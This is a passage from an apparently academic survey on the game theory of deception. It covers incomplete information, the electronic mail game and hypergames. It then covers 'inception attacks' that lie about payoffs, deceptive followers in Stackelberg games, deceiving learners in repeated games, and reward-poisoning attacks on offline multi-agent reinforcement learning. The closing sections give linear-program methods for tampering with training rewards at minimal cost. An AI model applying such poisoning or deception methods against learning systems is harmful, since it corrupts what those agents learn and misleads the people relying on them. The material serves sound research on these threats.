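The operator ruled out the flood because it knew the attacker's payoffs. Harsanyi showed how to model players who lack such knowledge in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, published in three parts in 1967 and 1968. Each player has a type, which determines its payoffs and its beliefs about the other players' types. The types are drawn at random from a probability distribution called the common prior, and each player learns only its own. In an equilibrium of the resulting Bayesian game, every type of every player maximises its expected payoff given what the other players' types do.

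In the two-router game from the introduction, router 1 earns the operator 0 if the attacker strikes router 1 and 4 if the attacker strikes router 2, while router 2 earns 3 and 1 in the same two cases. Suppose the attacker is either a thief, who always strikes router 1, or a saboteur, who always strikes router 2. If p is the probability of a thief, router 1 earns the operator 4(1 − p) on average, and router 2 earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. The operator should use router 2 if p is above one half and router 1 if it is below. An attacker who can push the operator's estimate of p across one half can therefore control which router the operator uses.

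The operator no longer needs to know the attacker's payoffs, but the model still requires common knowledge of the possible types, each type's payoffs, the prior and the players' rationality. That is reasonable in a card game, where everyone knows the deck and sees the cards dealt. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, argue that in many situations nothing like the deal takes place. Each party starts with beliefs about the payoffs, beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on, and the random draw of types is only a modelling device. An analyst who writes down a short list of types therefore also fixes the players' higher-order beliefs, which nobody can observe.

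### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) how much can depend on those levels. The table adapts a version of the game that Weinstein and Yildiz use, in which two players decide whether to attack. Here, two firms decide whether to invest, and the payoffs are multiplied by five. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and each entry is a firm's own payoff.

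| | Other firm invests | Other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest, conditions good** | 2 | −3 |
| **Invest, conditions bad** | −2 | −7 |
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 |

If good conditions were common knowledge, there would be an equilibrium in which both firms invest and another in which both stay out. But only firm 1 observes the conditions. If they are good, its computer automatically sends a message to firm 2. Firm 2's computer confirms receipt, firm 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability ε. Each firm then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to invest. With ε = 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average when conditions are good.

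Consider a firm whose computer has sent its last message and received no answer. Either that message disappeared, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the answer disappeared, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The firm's own message was therefore the lost one with probability

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε)

This is more than one half for every positive ε. With ε = 0.01 it is about 0.503.

First, suppose conditions are bad. Firm 1 stays out, because investing loses money whatever firm 2 does. Next, suppose firm 2 has received no message. Either conditions are bad or the first message disappeared, so the probability of bad conditions is 1/(1 + ε), which is at least one half. If firm 2 invested, it would be alone and lose 7 under bad conditions, and would gain at most 2 under good ones, so it stays out.

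Now suppose firm 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation. The probability is more than one half that firm 2 never received the message and is staying out. Investing would lose 3 in that case and gain at most 2 otherwise, an average loss of more than 0.5, so firm 1 stays out too. If firm 2 has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, its confirmation probably never arrived, in which case firm 1 is in the position just described and is staying out. By the same calculation, firm 2 stays out as well.

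The same argument applies after any number of messages, so neither firm ever invests, even when both know that conditions are good, both know that the other knows, and so on through hundreds of levels. More reliable messages make the exchange longer, but they never bring the crucial probability down to one half. The argument also works in Rubinstein's original game, which has different payoffs. Each state has its own best joint action, worth M to each player, and a player who chooses the riskier action alone loses L, which is greater than M.

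Weinstein and Yildiz also reverse the argument. They replace bad conditions with excellent ones, under which investing pays whatever the other firm does, and let half the messages fail. A firm that receives no answer then assigns probability 2/3 to the loss of its own last message, and by the same induction both firms always invest. With these payoffs, the reversed argument works only if messages fail more than a third of the time, because a firm must be at least 60% sure that its partner will invest before investing pays. After many messages, the firms in either version know that conditions are good, know that both know it, and so on up to a high level, yet the unique choice in one version is the opposite of that in the other.

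### Small changes in higher-order beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this sensitivity is general. A player's first-order belief is about the payoffs, its second-order belief is also about the other players' first-order beliefs, and so on. If an action is rationalizable for a type in a model with finitely many types, then for any finite number of orders of belief and any degree of precision, there is another type whose beliefs match the first type's that closely at all those orders and for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The action remains the only rationalizable one after any small enough further change to the second type's beliefs.

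The theorem assumes finitely many players and actions, and common belief in rationality at every order. It also assumes that the set of possible payoffs is rich, which means that every action is strictly dominant under some payoffs that common knowledge does not rule out. In the theorem, two types count as close if their beliefs agree up to a high order, however much they differ beyond it.

The three-router game illustrates the proof. Using router 1 is the operator's only best response to a strike on router 2. Suppose the operator keeps its first-order belief, which is its own view of the payoffs, but now believes that the attacker is certain of other payoffs, under which striking router 2 is dominant. The operator's only rationalizable choice is then router 1. Moving the certainty about other payoffs to a higher order of belief preserves more of the lower orders. For instance, the operator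 may believe that the attacker believes that the operator is certain of other payoffs. The theorem still holds if all the beliefs must come from a common prior.

Game theorists often narrow down rationalizable outcomes with extra criteria, such as choosing the equilibrium that is best for everyone. According to the theorem, if an analyst observes only finitely many orders of belief, these criteria add no robust predictions to those rationalizability already provides. Weinstein and Yildiz later extended the argument in *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* to infinite-horizon games where the distant future matters little, a condition that discounting satisfies when rewards are bounded. For any feasible payoffs in a repeated game that give each player at least what the others can hold it down to, some slight change in beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalizable ones.

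The required beliefs can seem contrived, but weakening the theorem's richness condition does not remove the problem. Someone in the hierarchy has to take seriously a player who is certain of payoffs that may be far from the truth. Penta (2013) calls the richness condition "an unnecessarily demanding robustness test" in many settings, since it drops every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs at once. An operator, for example, may reasonably regard it as common knowledge that no attacker wants to be caught. Penta and others have extended the theorem to games that do not satisfy the condition. Chen, Takahashi and Xiong (2014), in *The robust selection of rationalizability*, also require a selected action to survive small errors in the payoffs, and find that "almost all" selections are then fragile.

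The result is also weaker when the probabilities of the possible beliefs are known. Weinstein and Yildiz give an example in which an analyst assigns some prior probability to each version of the electronic mail game and to true common knowledge. Long exchanges of messages are rare, so an analyst who observes many orders of mutual knowledge can be almost certain that the players have common knowledge. The theorem therefore matters most when nobody has reliable probabilities for the possible beliefs, which is usual when a defender faces an unfamiliar attacker.

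Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that players would refuse to coordinate after many messages, and suggested that people do not reason by mathematical induction. In *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020) turn this suggestion into a condition on beliefs. When half the messages fail, staying out remains the only rationalizable choice if players' confidence in each other's rationality exceeds two-thirds at every level of belief. If confidence instead fades towards zero at high levels, investing becomes rationalizable again after enough messages.

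*Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) relaxes a different assumption, the common belief that everyone reasons through infinitely many levels. If this belief holds only up to some high but finite level, there are models in which every equilibrium with strict incentives is robust. In some games, high-order beliefs hardly matter anyway. *Impact of higher-order uncertainty* (Weinstein and Yildiz) identifies a stability condition under which the effect of all beliefs above order k shrinks exponentially as k grows.

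Given these results, the theorem limits what an analyst can rule out more than it predicts behaviour. The results also suggest that an attacker would rarely target the hundredth level of a victim's beliefs. It is much easier to change the victim's first-order belief with a plausible lie about the attacker's own payoffs.

### Players with different games in mind

In a Bayesian game, the players may be unsure of one another's types, but they must share the same list of possible types. Bennett dropped this requirement in *Toward a Theory of Hypergames* (1977). A hypergame is a collection of games, one for each player, with the participants, actions and payoffs as that player perceives them. Bennett and Dando later used hypergames to analyse the fall of France in 1940, when the French command did not seriously consider a main German attack through the Ardennes.

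Suppose the operator with three routers does not know about an attack that floods two routers at once. Its version of the game has only two columns, so it chooses between the fast routers with equal probability and expects to earn 2. The attacker has found a way to flood both routers that takes few resources, and this attack now earns it 5. In the attacker's version of the game, flooding is the best choice against either fast router. The operator therefore earns 0, whereas router 3 would have earned it 1.

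One can rewrite this hypergame as a Bayesian game by giving the operator a type that assigns probability zero to a flood. The two players then have no common prior. Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero, so no warning sign will make the operator expect a flood unless it changes its model. Hypergame theorists distinguish cases where nobody notices that the players' games differ from cases where at least one player does. An attacker who notices can work out the operator's choice from the operator's mistaken game.

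### Recognised and unrecognised gaps

The firms in the electronic mail game and the operator in the hypergame all lack common knowledge, but only the firms are aware of it. Each firm gives up a profit of 2 because it cannot rule out that the other will stay out. An adversary could exploit this caution, for example by making messages between two defenders unreliable so that they fail to act together.

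The operator falsely believes that the structure of its game is common knowledge. If it recognised this mistake, it could allow for a flood. If a flood has probability d and the two single strikes are otherwise equally likely, a fast router earns 2(1 − d) on average, so router 3 is better when d is above one half. Without an estimate of d, the operator could still use router 3 to guarantee a payoff of 1. But an operator who is sure that the attacker will never flood has no reason to make either calculation, and an attacker who knows this can plan around the operator's choice.

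## Theory of lying about payoffs to an opponent who assumes rationality

A rational victim that believes a lie about the attacker's payoffs predicts the wrong action for the attacker, as the operator did in the router game. McMahan and colleagues analyse such lies in Markov games and call them inception attacks, after the idea of planting a thought in someone's mind.

### What the two players know and optimise

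The game lasts a fixed number of steps. Only the attacker knows both players' true rewards, and the victim relies on a false version of the attacker's rewards, R₂†, which the attacker chose. From R₂† the victim derives a set Π of policies that the attacker might play, and it plans for the worst of them:

choose π₁ to maximise min over π₂ in Π of V₁(π₁, π₂)

The attacker knows how the victim forms Π, so it can compute the victim's optimal policies. There may be several, and the attacker can't tell which one the victim will use. If Π₁* is the set of these policies, the attacker solves a similar problem:

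choose π₂ to maximise min over π₁ in Π₁* of V₂(π₁, π₂)

McMahan and colleagues call this principle worst-case rationality and take it from the robust games of Aghassi and Bertsimas. Each player optimises against the worst case it considers possible, but the victim's set of possible cases is based on a lie, while the attacker's is accurate. The best inception attack is the R₂† that gives the attacker the highest guaranteed value.

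### A two-by-two example

McMahan and colleagues illustrate the attack with a one-step game. Each cell shows the victim's true reward, then the attacker's.

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays U** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Victim plays D** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that the victim knows these payoffs. If it ever played U, the attacker would respond with L, and the victim would then do better with D. The victim therefore plays D in every Nash equilibrium, and the attacker gets 0.

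McMahan and colleagues state that D against L is the only equilibrium, but there is a range of equilibria. Against D the attacker earns nothing from either action, so it can use any mixture that keeps D a best response, which means playing L at least half the time. A victim that considers all these mixtures possible can guarantee itself 0.5, for example by playing D, and the attacker still can't count on more than 0.

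Now suppose the attacker falsely claims that R earns it 5 + ε against U and ε against D, where ε is a small positive number, but reports its rewards for L truthfully. R then appears dominant, so the victim expects R and plays U, hoping for a payoff of 1. The attacker instead plays L and gets 5, the most it can earn in this game, while the victim gets 0.

A victim that ignored the story and played its security strategy would choose U and D with equal probability and earn 0.5 on average whatever the attacker did. The attacker would earn 2.5 by playing L. Distrust therefore limits the victim's loss, but the attacker still earns much more than it would against a correctly informed victim.

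### From false rewards to a false policy

Finding the best lie looks difficult because there are infinitely many false reward functions, and the attacker must solve the victim's planning problem and then its own to evaluate each one. McMahan and colleagues narrow the search to false rewards that make one policy strictly dominant for the attacker, by at least a fixed margin, in every state and at every step.

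This restriction requires only that the victim believe the alleged rewards and expect the attacker to avoid strictly dominated strategies. A victim that looks for a Nash equilibrium, a maximin solution or an equilibrium in dominant strategies will make the same prediction, so its set Π contains only the dominant policy.

The victim behaves the same way under any two reward functions that make the same policy dominant, so the attacker can choose a false policy first and then invent rewards to match it. For example, it can claim to receive a bonus whenever it follows the false policy, whatever the victim does, and nothing otherwise. Because a strictly dominant policy never randomises, the attacker needs to search only a finite set of deterministic policies.

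The margin helps the attacker against a more careful victim. Suppose the victim in the example allows for an error of up to δ in each of the attacker's alleged payoffs. If ε is greater than 2δ, R is dominant for every payoff in that range, and the victim still plays U. The attacker can therefore overcome a small allowance for error by exaggerating more.

### Computing the attack

An attacker has a finite but very large number of deterministic policies. With two actions in each of ten states over ten steps, it has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. McMahan and colleagues avoid checking each one by working backwards from the last step and solving linear programs in each state.

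Consider a single step. Let A and B be the matrices of the victim's and the attacker's true rewards, and suppose the attacker pretends that action j is dominant. Let a be column j of A, which lists what the victim would earn from each of its actions if the attacker really played j. The largest entry of a is z*, the best payoff that the victim thinks it can get. Its best responses are the probability vectors x with xᵀa ≥ z*. The attacker wants the probabilities y that earn it the most against the least favourable best response:

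max over y of min over x of xᵀBy, subject to xᵀa ≥ z*

A maximum over a minimum is not a linear program. For a fixed y, however, the inner minimisation is one, and by linear-programming duality it has the same value as a certain maximisation. The attacker can therefore replace the minimum with that maximum and solve a single linear program:

maximise z*w − α over y, w and α, subject to α + (By)ᵢ − waᵢ ≥ 0 for every victim action i

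Here y is a probability vector. The nonnegative variable w corresponds to the constraint that x is a best response, and α corresponds to the constraint that the entries of x add up to 1. In the example, the attacker gets 5 by pretending that R is dominant and 0 by pretending that L is dominant, so it pretends that R is dominant.

The method also works if the victim considers several policies and all their mixtures possible. The program then has one constraint and one variable w for each policy. If the victim considers every policy possible, the program gives the attacker's best reply to a security strategy, which yields 2.5 in the example.

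In a longer game, the matrices also include the expected value of the next state, as in backward induction. In every state, the attacker tries each action as the pretended one and keeps the one that earns it the most. It records its own real value from that state on and the value the victim falsely expects. It uses both values in the matrices for the previous step, because the victim's earlier choices depend on what it expects later. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, the attacker evaluates 200 pretended actions, and the total work grows polynomially with the size of the game.

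### Lies that the algorithm misses

In a one-step game, this procedure finds the best lie that makes a single action dominant. McMahan and colleagues state that it also does so in longer games, but a small example shows that it can fail. Suppose that at the first step the victim chooses whether to enter a joint project. Staying out ends the game and gives the victim 0.5 and the attacker nothing. Entering earns nothing immediately and leads to a second step with these true payoffs, the victim's first:

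| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays U** | 0.1, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **Victim plays D** | 0, 4 | 1, 0 |

If the attacker pretends that L is dominant, the victim plays U, expecting 0.1, and the attacker earns 5 by playing R. If the attacker pretends that R is dominant, the victim plays D, expecting 1, and the attacker earns 4 by playing L. The algorithm starts at the last step and keeps the lie that L is dominant, because 5 is more than 4. But at the first step, the victim prefers a certain 0.5 to an expected 0.1 and stays out, so the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker had pretended that R was dominant, the victim would have entered and the attacker would have earned 4.

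The algorithm fails here because it chooses the later lie without considering whether the victim will reach the state where that lie benefits the attacker. This problem cannot arise if the victim's actions do not affect the next state. In other games, an attacker might have to keep several candidate lies for each later state, and the polynomial bound does not cover that larger search.

An attacker can sometimes gain more by feigning payoffs that leave the victim uncertain than by feigning payoffs that make one action dominant. Suppose a network operator has two fast routers, each of which earns 4 unless the attacker strikes it, in which case it earns 0. A slow router always earns 3. The attacker has secretly tapped the slow router and gains only if traffic goes there. An operator who is sure which fast router will be struck uses the other one, so feigning a dominant action never brings traffic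 to the slow router. If the attacker instead pretends to be indifferent between the two strikes, the operator can't predict the strike and takes the guaranteed 3.

McMahan and colleagues note that their algorithm extends to lies that make several actions equally dominant, but checking every possible set of actions would take a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with each additional action. They do not solve the problem of finding the best lie among all false reward functions.

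### If the victim doubts the story or notices the lie

The attacker must know how the victim forms its beliefs. McMahan and colleagues go further and assume that the victim's set of possible attacker policies is common knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with successful deception. A victim that knew the attacker had chosen the alleged rewards and could predict its reaction to them would have good reason to ignore them. The model better describes a victim that applies standard game theory to the payoffs it has without asking where they came from.

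An attacker may lose nothing by guessing wrong about the victim. If the victim in the two-by-two game doesn't believe the lie and plays D, the attacker earns 0 by playing L, the same as if it had been honest. Lying is riskier when the action that exploits a fooled victim does badly against a sceptical one.

The victim in this model also never revises its beliefs. That makes no difference in a one-step game, but it matters if the players repeat the two-by-two game ten times. The victim is certain that the attacker will play R, and the first L contradicts this. The algorithm does not account for the contradiction and predicts a total payoff of 50 for the attacker. If the victim instead switched permanently to D after the first L, the attacker would get only 5, and if it switched to its security strategy, the attacker would get 5 + 9 × 2.5 = 27.5. When the stakes vary, an attacker that expects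 to be found out has a reason to play R until the most valuable round and then switch to L.

Some work on hypergames considers how the victim might detect the deception. In *Deceptive Labeling* (2020), the victim discovers its mistake when the attacker takes an action that would be irrational in the victim's version of the game. A stealthy strategy avoids such actions until the attacker reaches a position from which it can win the true game. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) also requires deceptive strategies to look rational to the victim. Playing L in the two-by-two game would violate this requirement immediately, because the lie makes L strictly dominated. *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2023) points out that if the attacker hides some of its available actions, the victim may notice its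 mistake only after a delay.

A victim that updates its beliefs correctly can still be deceived to some extent. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), the deceiver is a defender who privately knows which of two types it is. The attacker, who targets one of two assets, watches where the defender places its resources and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. At one decision point, moving towards one asset gives the attacker −19 or 1, depending on the defender's type, and moving towards the other gives it 4 or −25. If the two types seem equally likely, both moves lose on average, −9 for the first and −10.5 for the second. The defender does best in equilibrium by maintaining this uncertainty. It cannot consistently make the attacker certain of something false, because beliefs that follow Bayes' rule in equilibrium are correct on average.

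### Imitating another type in a Stackelberg game

So far, the attacker has lied about its payoffs in advance and then acted contrary to the lie. An attacker can also lie through its behaviour, by consistently acting as a player with other payoffs would. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try different commitments and learn from the responses, but these methods usually assume the responses are honest. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu et al., 2019) studies a follower who responds as one with different payoffs would.

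In their example, a defender patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one of them. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B, and the two types are equally likely. Each cell shows the payoffs of the defender, a type A poacher and a type B poacher, in that order.

| | Poacher attacks area 1 | Poacher attacks area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender patrols area 1** | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
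| **Defender patrols area 2** | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

The best commitment against type A is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks area 1, which gives the defender 0.5. The convention is reasonable because the defender can break the tie itself by shifting its strategy very slightly. Against type B, the best commitment is to patrol each area half the time, which gives both players 0.

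A type A poacher does better by imitating type B. The defender then patrols each area half the time, the poacher attacks area 1, and his true payoff is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 instead of 0. Type B has no reason to imitate type A, so the defender sees type B behaviour every time. The defender's average payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.

The defender can prevent this by anticipating the imitation. It keeps the same patrols, except that it visits area 1 very slightly more often when the poacher behaves like type B. A real type B poacher then attacks area 2, and the defender loses 0.005. A type A poacher imitating type B would also have to attack area 2, where he loses 1/3 on average, so he prefers to be honest. The defender's average payoff recovers to 0.2475.

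Gan and colleagues also construct games in which a leader who plans for deception earns arbitrarily many times more than one who ignores it. In one game, the leader tries to match its strategy to the follower's type. One type profits from imitating the other, and a leader who ignores this always gets a tiny payoff ε. The leader could have averaged 0.5 by always playing the strategy suited to the imitating type.

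The follower's deception can also help the leader. Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. If the follower prefers to defect whatever the leader does, the leader has no reason to cooperate. But if the follower convincingly behaves as though it values mutual cooperation at 1, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and both get −1 instead of −2.

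Gan and colleagues generated games with random payoffs and varied how strongly the players' interests conflicted. A leader who trusted a deceitful follower usually earned nearly as much, on average, as one who faced an honest follower. The loss was larger when there were more possible follower types and when those types differed in how strongly their interests opposed the leader's. Random games contain many harmless lies, so these averages are poor evidence of the harm a follower can do by choosing which game to exploit.

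Planning for a follower's deception is computationally harder for the leader than deceiving is for the follower. If followers are honest, the leader can compute its best strategy against each type separately in polynomial time. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the leader's best policy is NP-hard when followers are deceitful. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the optimal payoff, where n is the number of types, even if the follower has only three actions. The problem is tractable when the number of types is small and fixed.

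### Feigning any payoffs

A follower that isn't limited to a list of types has far more lies to choose from. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) allow the follower to behave according to any payoff matrix and prove that it can still compute its best lie in polynomial time.

Suppose the leader earns 1 if it plays its first action and the follower accepts, and 0 otherwise. Accepting earns the follower 0 against the leader's first action and 1 against its second, while refusing always earns it 0.1. If the leader plays its first action with probability x, accepting earns the follower 1 − x on average, so the follower accepts as long as x is at most 0.9. A leader that knows these payoffs chooses x = 0.9, which earns it 0.9 and the follower 0.1. But the follower can exaggerate the value of refusing, as a negotiator might exaggerate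 a rival offer. If it behaves as though refusing were worth 0.99, it accepts only when x is at most 0.01, so the leader chooses x = 0.01 and earns 0.01, while the follower earns 0.99.

A follower can push the leader only so far in this way. Suppose the follower wants the leader to commit to a strategy x, to which it would respond with action j. It can threaten to respond to any other commitment with the action that is worst for the leader. The leader can then get at most M by refusing x, where M is the payoff that its security strategy guarantees. It therefore accepts x only if x and j together give it at least M.

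Not every pattern of threats is consistent with a payoff matrix, and a leader might notice one that isn't. Birmpas and colleagues prove that this doesn't weaken the follower. For every outcome that gives the leader at least M, some payoff matrix makes that outcome an equilibrium, and the follower can compute such a matrix in polynomial time. If several equilibria exist, the leader may choose one the follower didn't intend, but the follower can remove the ambiguity with an arbitrarily small loss.

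The inception attack can leave the victim with less than it could have guaranteed itself. In the two-by-two game, the victim received 0 instead of 0.5. It mispredicted the attacker's response because the attacker abandons the false policy when it acts. In the Stackelberg game, the deceived leader is wrong about the follower's payoffs but still predicts the follower's response correctly, so it receives the payoff it expected.

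The defender's remedy in the poaching example also depends on the poacher continuing to imitate the same type. If a type A poacher could imitate type B while the defender was learning and then attack area 1, he would still earn 1. Gan and colleagues leave this kind of switching to future work.

### Deceiving an opponent who learns from past play

In repeated games, a player can deceive even an opponent who knows all the payoffs by misleading it about future actions. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study opponents whose behaviour depends only on how often the deceiver has played each action. Most of their results concern a learner that always plays the action that would have earned it the most against the deceiver's past actions. This strategy is best if the deceiver draws its actions at random from a fixed distribution, but a deceiver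 can instead choose actions that create a false pattern.

To measure the gain, they compare deception with honest play, which they define as announcing a mixed strategy and sticking to it. The best honest strategy is the one that a Stackelberg leader would choose. Over T rounds, the deception bonus is

(the most that any sequence of actions can earn) − T × (the payoff per round of the best announced strategy)

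Randomising does not count as deception by this definition, because the opponent knows the probabilities.

In one guessing game, the deceiver plays a or b, and the learner guesses a, guesses b or abstains. A correct guess gives the learner 1 and the deceiver -1, and a wrong guess gives the learner -1 and the deceiver 1. Abstaining gives the learner a tiny positive amount and the deceiver 0. The deceiver's best announced strategy is to play a and b with equal probability. The learner then abstains, so the deceiver earns 0.

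Now suppose the deceiver alternates between b and a, starting with b. The learner has no history at first, so it breaks the tie in a fixed order and guesses a, which is wrong. Having seen one b, it guesses b and is wrong again. After one b and one a, guessing looks worthless and it abstains. The deceiver plays b in that round, so the learner has now seen b more often and guesses b in the next round, when the deceiver plays a. From then on it alternates between abstaining and guessing wrongly. The deceiver earns 51 in 100 rounds, and its gain continues to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

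The bonus can also be arbitrarily large in a single round. If the deceiver has a third action that earns it a prize of any size when the learner abstains, it can play b and a once each and then collect the prize. The learner loses the same amount and never abstains after that round.

Deception gains nothing if the opponent has a strictly dominant action. In an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, the deceiver would earn 10 if it could persuade the opponent to play its inferior action. The opponent's better action earns the opponent 1 whatever the deceiver does, so no history makes the inferior action look attractive, and the deceiver can earn at most 1 per round. An inception attack also gains nothing against a victim with a dominant action. The victim does not need to predict the attacker, so a lie about the attacker's payoffs does not change its choice.

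Between these extremes, the deceiver may have to give up immediate rewards to shape what the learner expects. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a game in which always taking the best immediate payoff earns 1 per round, while sacrificing the payoff in every other round earns a much larger prize in the rounds between. They also construct a game that requires very long preparation. The deceiver has only four preparatory actions and a final one that collects the prize, but the shortest sequence that prepares for and collects it takes 12,901 rounds.

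Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding a sequence that earns any fixed fraction of the best possible total is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. However, the proof uses games that grow with the problem, and planning is manageable when the deceiver has few actions. Because the learner considers only the counts, the deceiver can compute the best total for each combination of counts, working from short histories to long ones. The work grows as Tᵏ, where k is the number of the deceiver's actions.

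They also measured the bonus in games with random payoffs between −1 and 1, averaging over 500 trials. It was large in zero-sum games and consistently small in games where the two players' payoffs were independent. It grew with the number of actions in zero-sum games, and roughly in proportion to the number of rounds in both kinds. These figures apply to a learner that follows a predictable rule the deceiver knows in advance. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows that an opponent can still steer a randomising learner to a different equilibrium if the opponent has a signal correlated with the learner's random exploration.

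An attacker can't credibly lie about its payoffs if the victim knows that the game is zero-sum, because the victim can infer the attacker's payoffs from its own. Gan and colleagues likewise found that deception mattered less as their random games approached zero-sum, because the follower types became more alike. But the attacker can still mislead the victim about its next action, which its payoffs don't reveal. A learner that infers the next action from past play can lose round after round in a zero-sum game.

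## Theory of altering rewards or data to create a chosen equilibrium

An inception attack falsifies only the attacker's own payoffs, so it cannot influence a victim that has a dominant strategy or plays its security strategy. An attacker that can change the victims' own rewards, or the data from which they estimate those rewards, can avoid this limit by making almost any action look dominant.

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an attack on agents that learn only from a fixed set of past records. Each record lists a state, the agents' joint action, their rewards and the next state. An outside attacker sees the records before the agents do and changes only the rewards. The attacker wants each agent to learn a chosen target policy, and tries to minimise the sum of the absolute changes to the recorded rewards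 because smaller changes take less effort and are harder to detect.

### Making the target dominant

The attacker assumes only that an agent will play a strictly dominant policy if it has one. To recognise such a policy, an agent needs the joint actions and its own rewards, but not the other agents' rewards.

Suppose two network operators, A and B, each decide whether to share or withhold intrusion reports. The game has one state and one step, and both operators know that rewards lie between −5 and 5. The data contain each joint action N times, always with the rewards shown below, where A's reward is listed first. The rewards come from an example by Wu and colleagues.

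| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A withholds** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Sharing is dominant for both operators, beating withholding by 1 in every comparison. If the operators treat the average recorded rewards as the true ones, an attacker who wants both to withhold must reverse four comparisons, two for each operator. In each, it must remove sharing's lead of 1 and give withholding a lead, say 0.1. It can do this by subtracting 1.1 from every recorded reward for sharing. A then sees 1.9 for sharing and 2 for withholding when B shares, and −0.1 and 0 when B withholds. The four comparisons involve different rewards, so any attack that gives withholding this lead must change the recorded rewards by a total of at least 4 × 1.1 × N, or 4.4N.

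Without a lead, the two actions would be tied and a rational operator could choose either. Any positive lead is enough, so attacks costing 4.4N, 4.04N and 4.004N all succeed, but one costing exactly 4N fails. There is therefore no minimum-cost successful attack. A linear program also can't require the lead to be greater than zero, because it doesn't allow strict inequalities. Wu and colleagues solve both problems by requiring a lead of at least a fixed margin ι, which can be as small as the learners' numerical precision allows.

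Attacking each operator separately, as if it were learning alone, can lead the attacker to change rewards more than necessary. Suppose the attacker instead wants both operators to share. They will do so anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. But a single-agent method ignores the other operator's action and uses only A's own results, in which sharing earned 3 or 1 and withholding earned 2 or 0. If the records contained mostly cases in which one operator shared and the other withheld, sharing would seem to earn about 1 and withholding about 2, and the method would alter rewards unnecessarily.

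### Victims that allow for uncertainty

More careful learners treat the recorded average as an estimate. For each joint action, they consider every reward within some distance ρ of the average plausible, and ρ shrinks as the number of records grows. They also consider a range of transition probabilities plausible. The attacker need not know which of these games a learner will solve, because it makes the target policy dominant in all of them. In a one-step game, it solves this problem:

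minimise the total change in recorded rewards, subject to m(target) − ρ ≥ m(other) + ρ + ι

Here m is the average reward after the attack. The constraint applies to each player, each of its other actions and each combination of the other players' actions. Every altered reward must also stay within the permitted range. The constraints are linear, so the problem is a linear program.

In the example, each comparison now requires a change of 1 + 2ρ + ι. Wu and colleagues give a standard formula for ρ, which yields ρ ≈ 20.9/√N for 95% confidence in all four cells together. The smallest attacks with ι = 0.1 are as follows.

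| Records of each joint action | ρ | Change per comparison | Total cost | Average change per recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.93 | 10.97 | 790 | 5.48 |
| 100 | 2.09 | 5.29 | 2,115 | 2.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 1.52 | 60,747 | 0.76 |

Widening the set of plausible games can never reduce how much the attacker must change, because an attack that works for every game in the wider set also works for every game in any narrower set within it. Widening the set makes the attack impossible only in extreme cases. For example, with 17 records per joint action, ρ is 5.08, and even rewards of 5 for withholding and −5 for sharing could not separate the two ranges.

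Such cautious operators would learn little from honest records either. Sharing is actually better by 1, so the operators can establish from honest records that it is dominant only if 2ρ is below 1, which takes 1,753 records of each joint action. They could not tell from 100 honest records which action was better, but 100 poisoned ones would make them confident that withholding was. Their confidence ranges account for chance variation but not for tampering, and the attacker can invent a difference much larger than the real one.

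Worst-case planning doesn't help either. If withholding is better in every plausible game, its worst case is also better. Withholding is also the operators' security strategy, which they compute from their own rewards, and those rewards are now false.

### Longer games and more players

In a game with several steps, the attacker works backwards from the last step, keeping a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action. At every step and state, the lower bound for the target action must exceed the upper bound for each alternative by ι. As in the inception attack, duality turns the problem into a single linear program.

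Uncertainty accumulates over the steps. If rewards lie between −b and b and the game has H steps, Wu and colleagues prove that an attack exists whenever

ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ

for every ρ in the records. If the operators played their game ten times in a row, 826 records of each joint action at each step would be enough, compared with 18 for a single step. The records must also include every joint action in every state at every step. If one is missing, some learners can assume whatever they like about it, and the attacker cannot be sure of controlling them.

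The amount the attacker must change can grow exponentially with the number of players, because a dominant action must be best whatever the others do. In a game with ten players and five actions each, every player faces 5⁹, or almost two million, combinations of the others' actions. Wu and colleagues construct records in which the attacker must reverse a comparison for each combination. The attack requires such large changes because it assumes little about how the players reason.

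### Faking a Nash equilibrium

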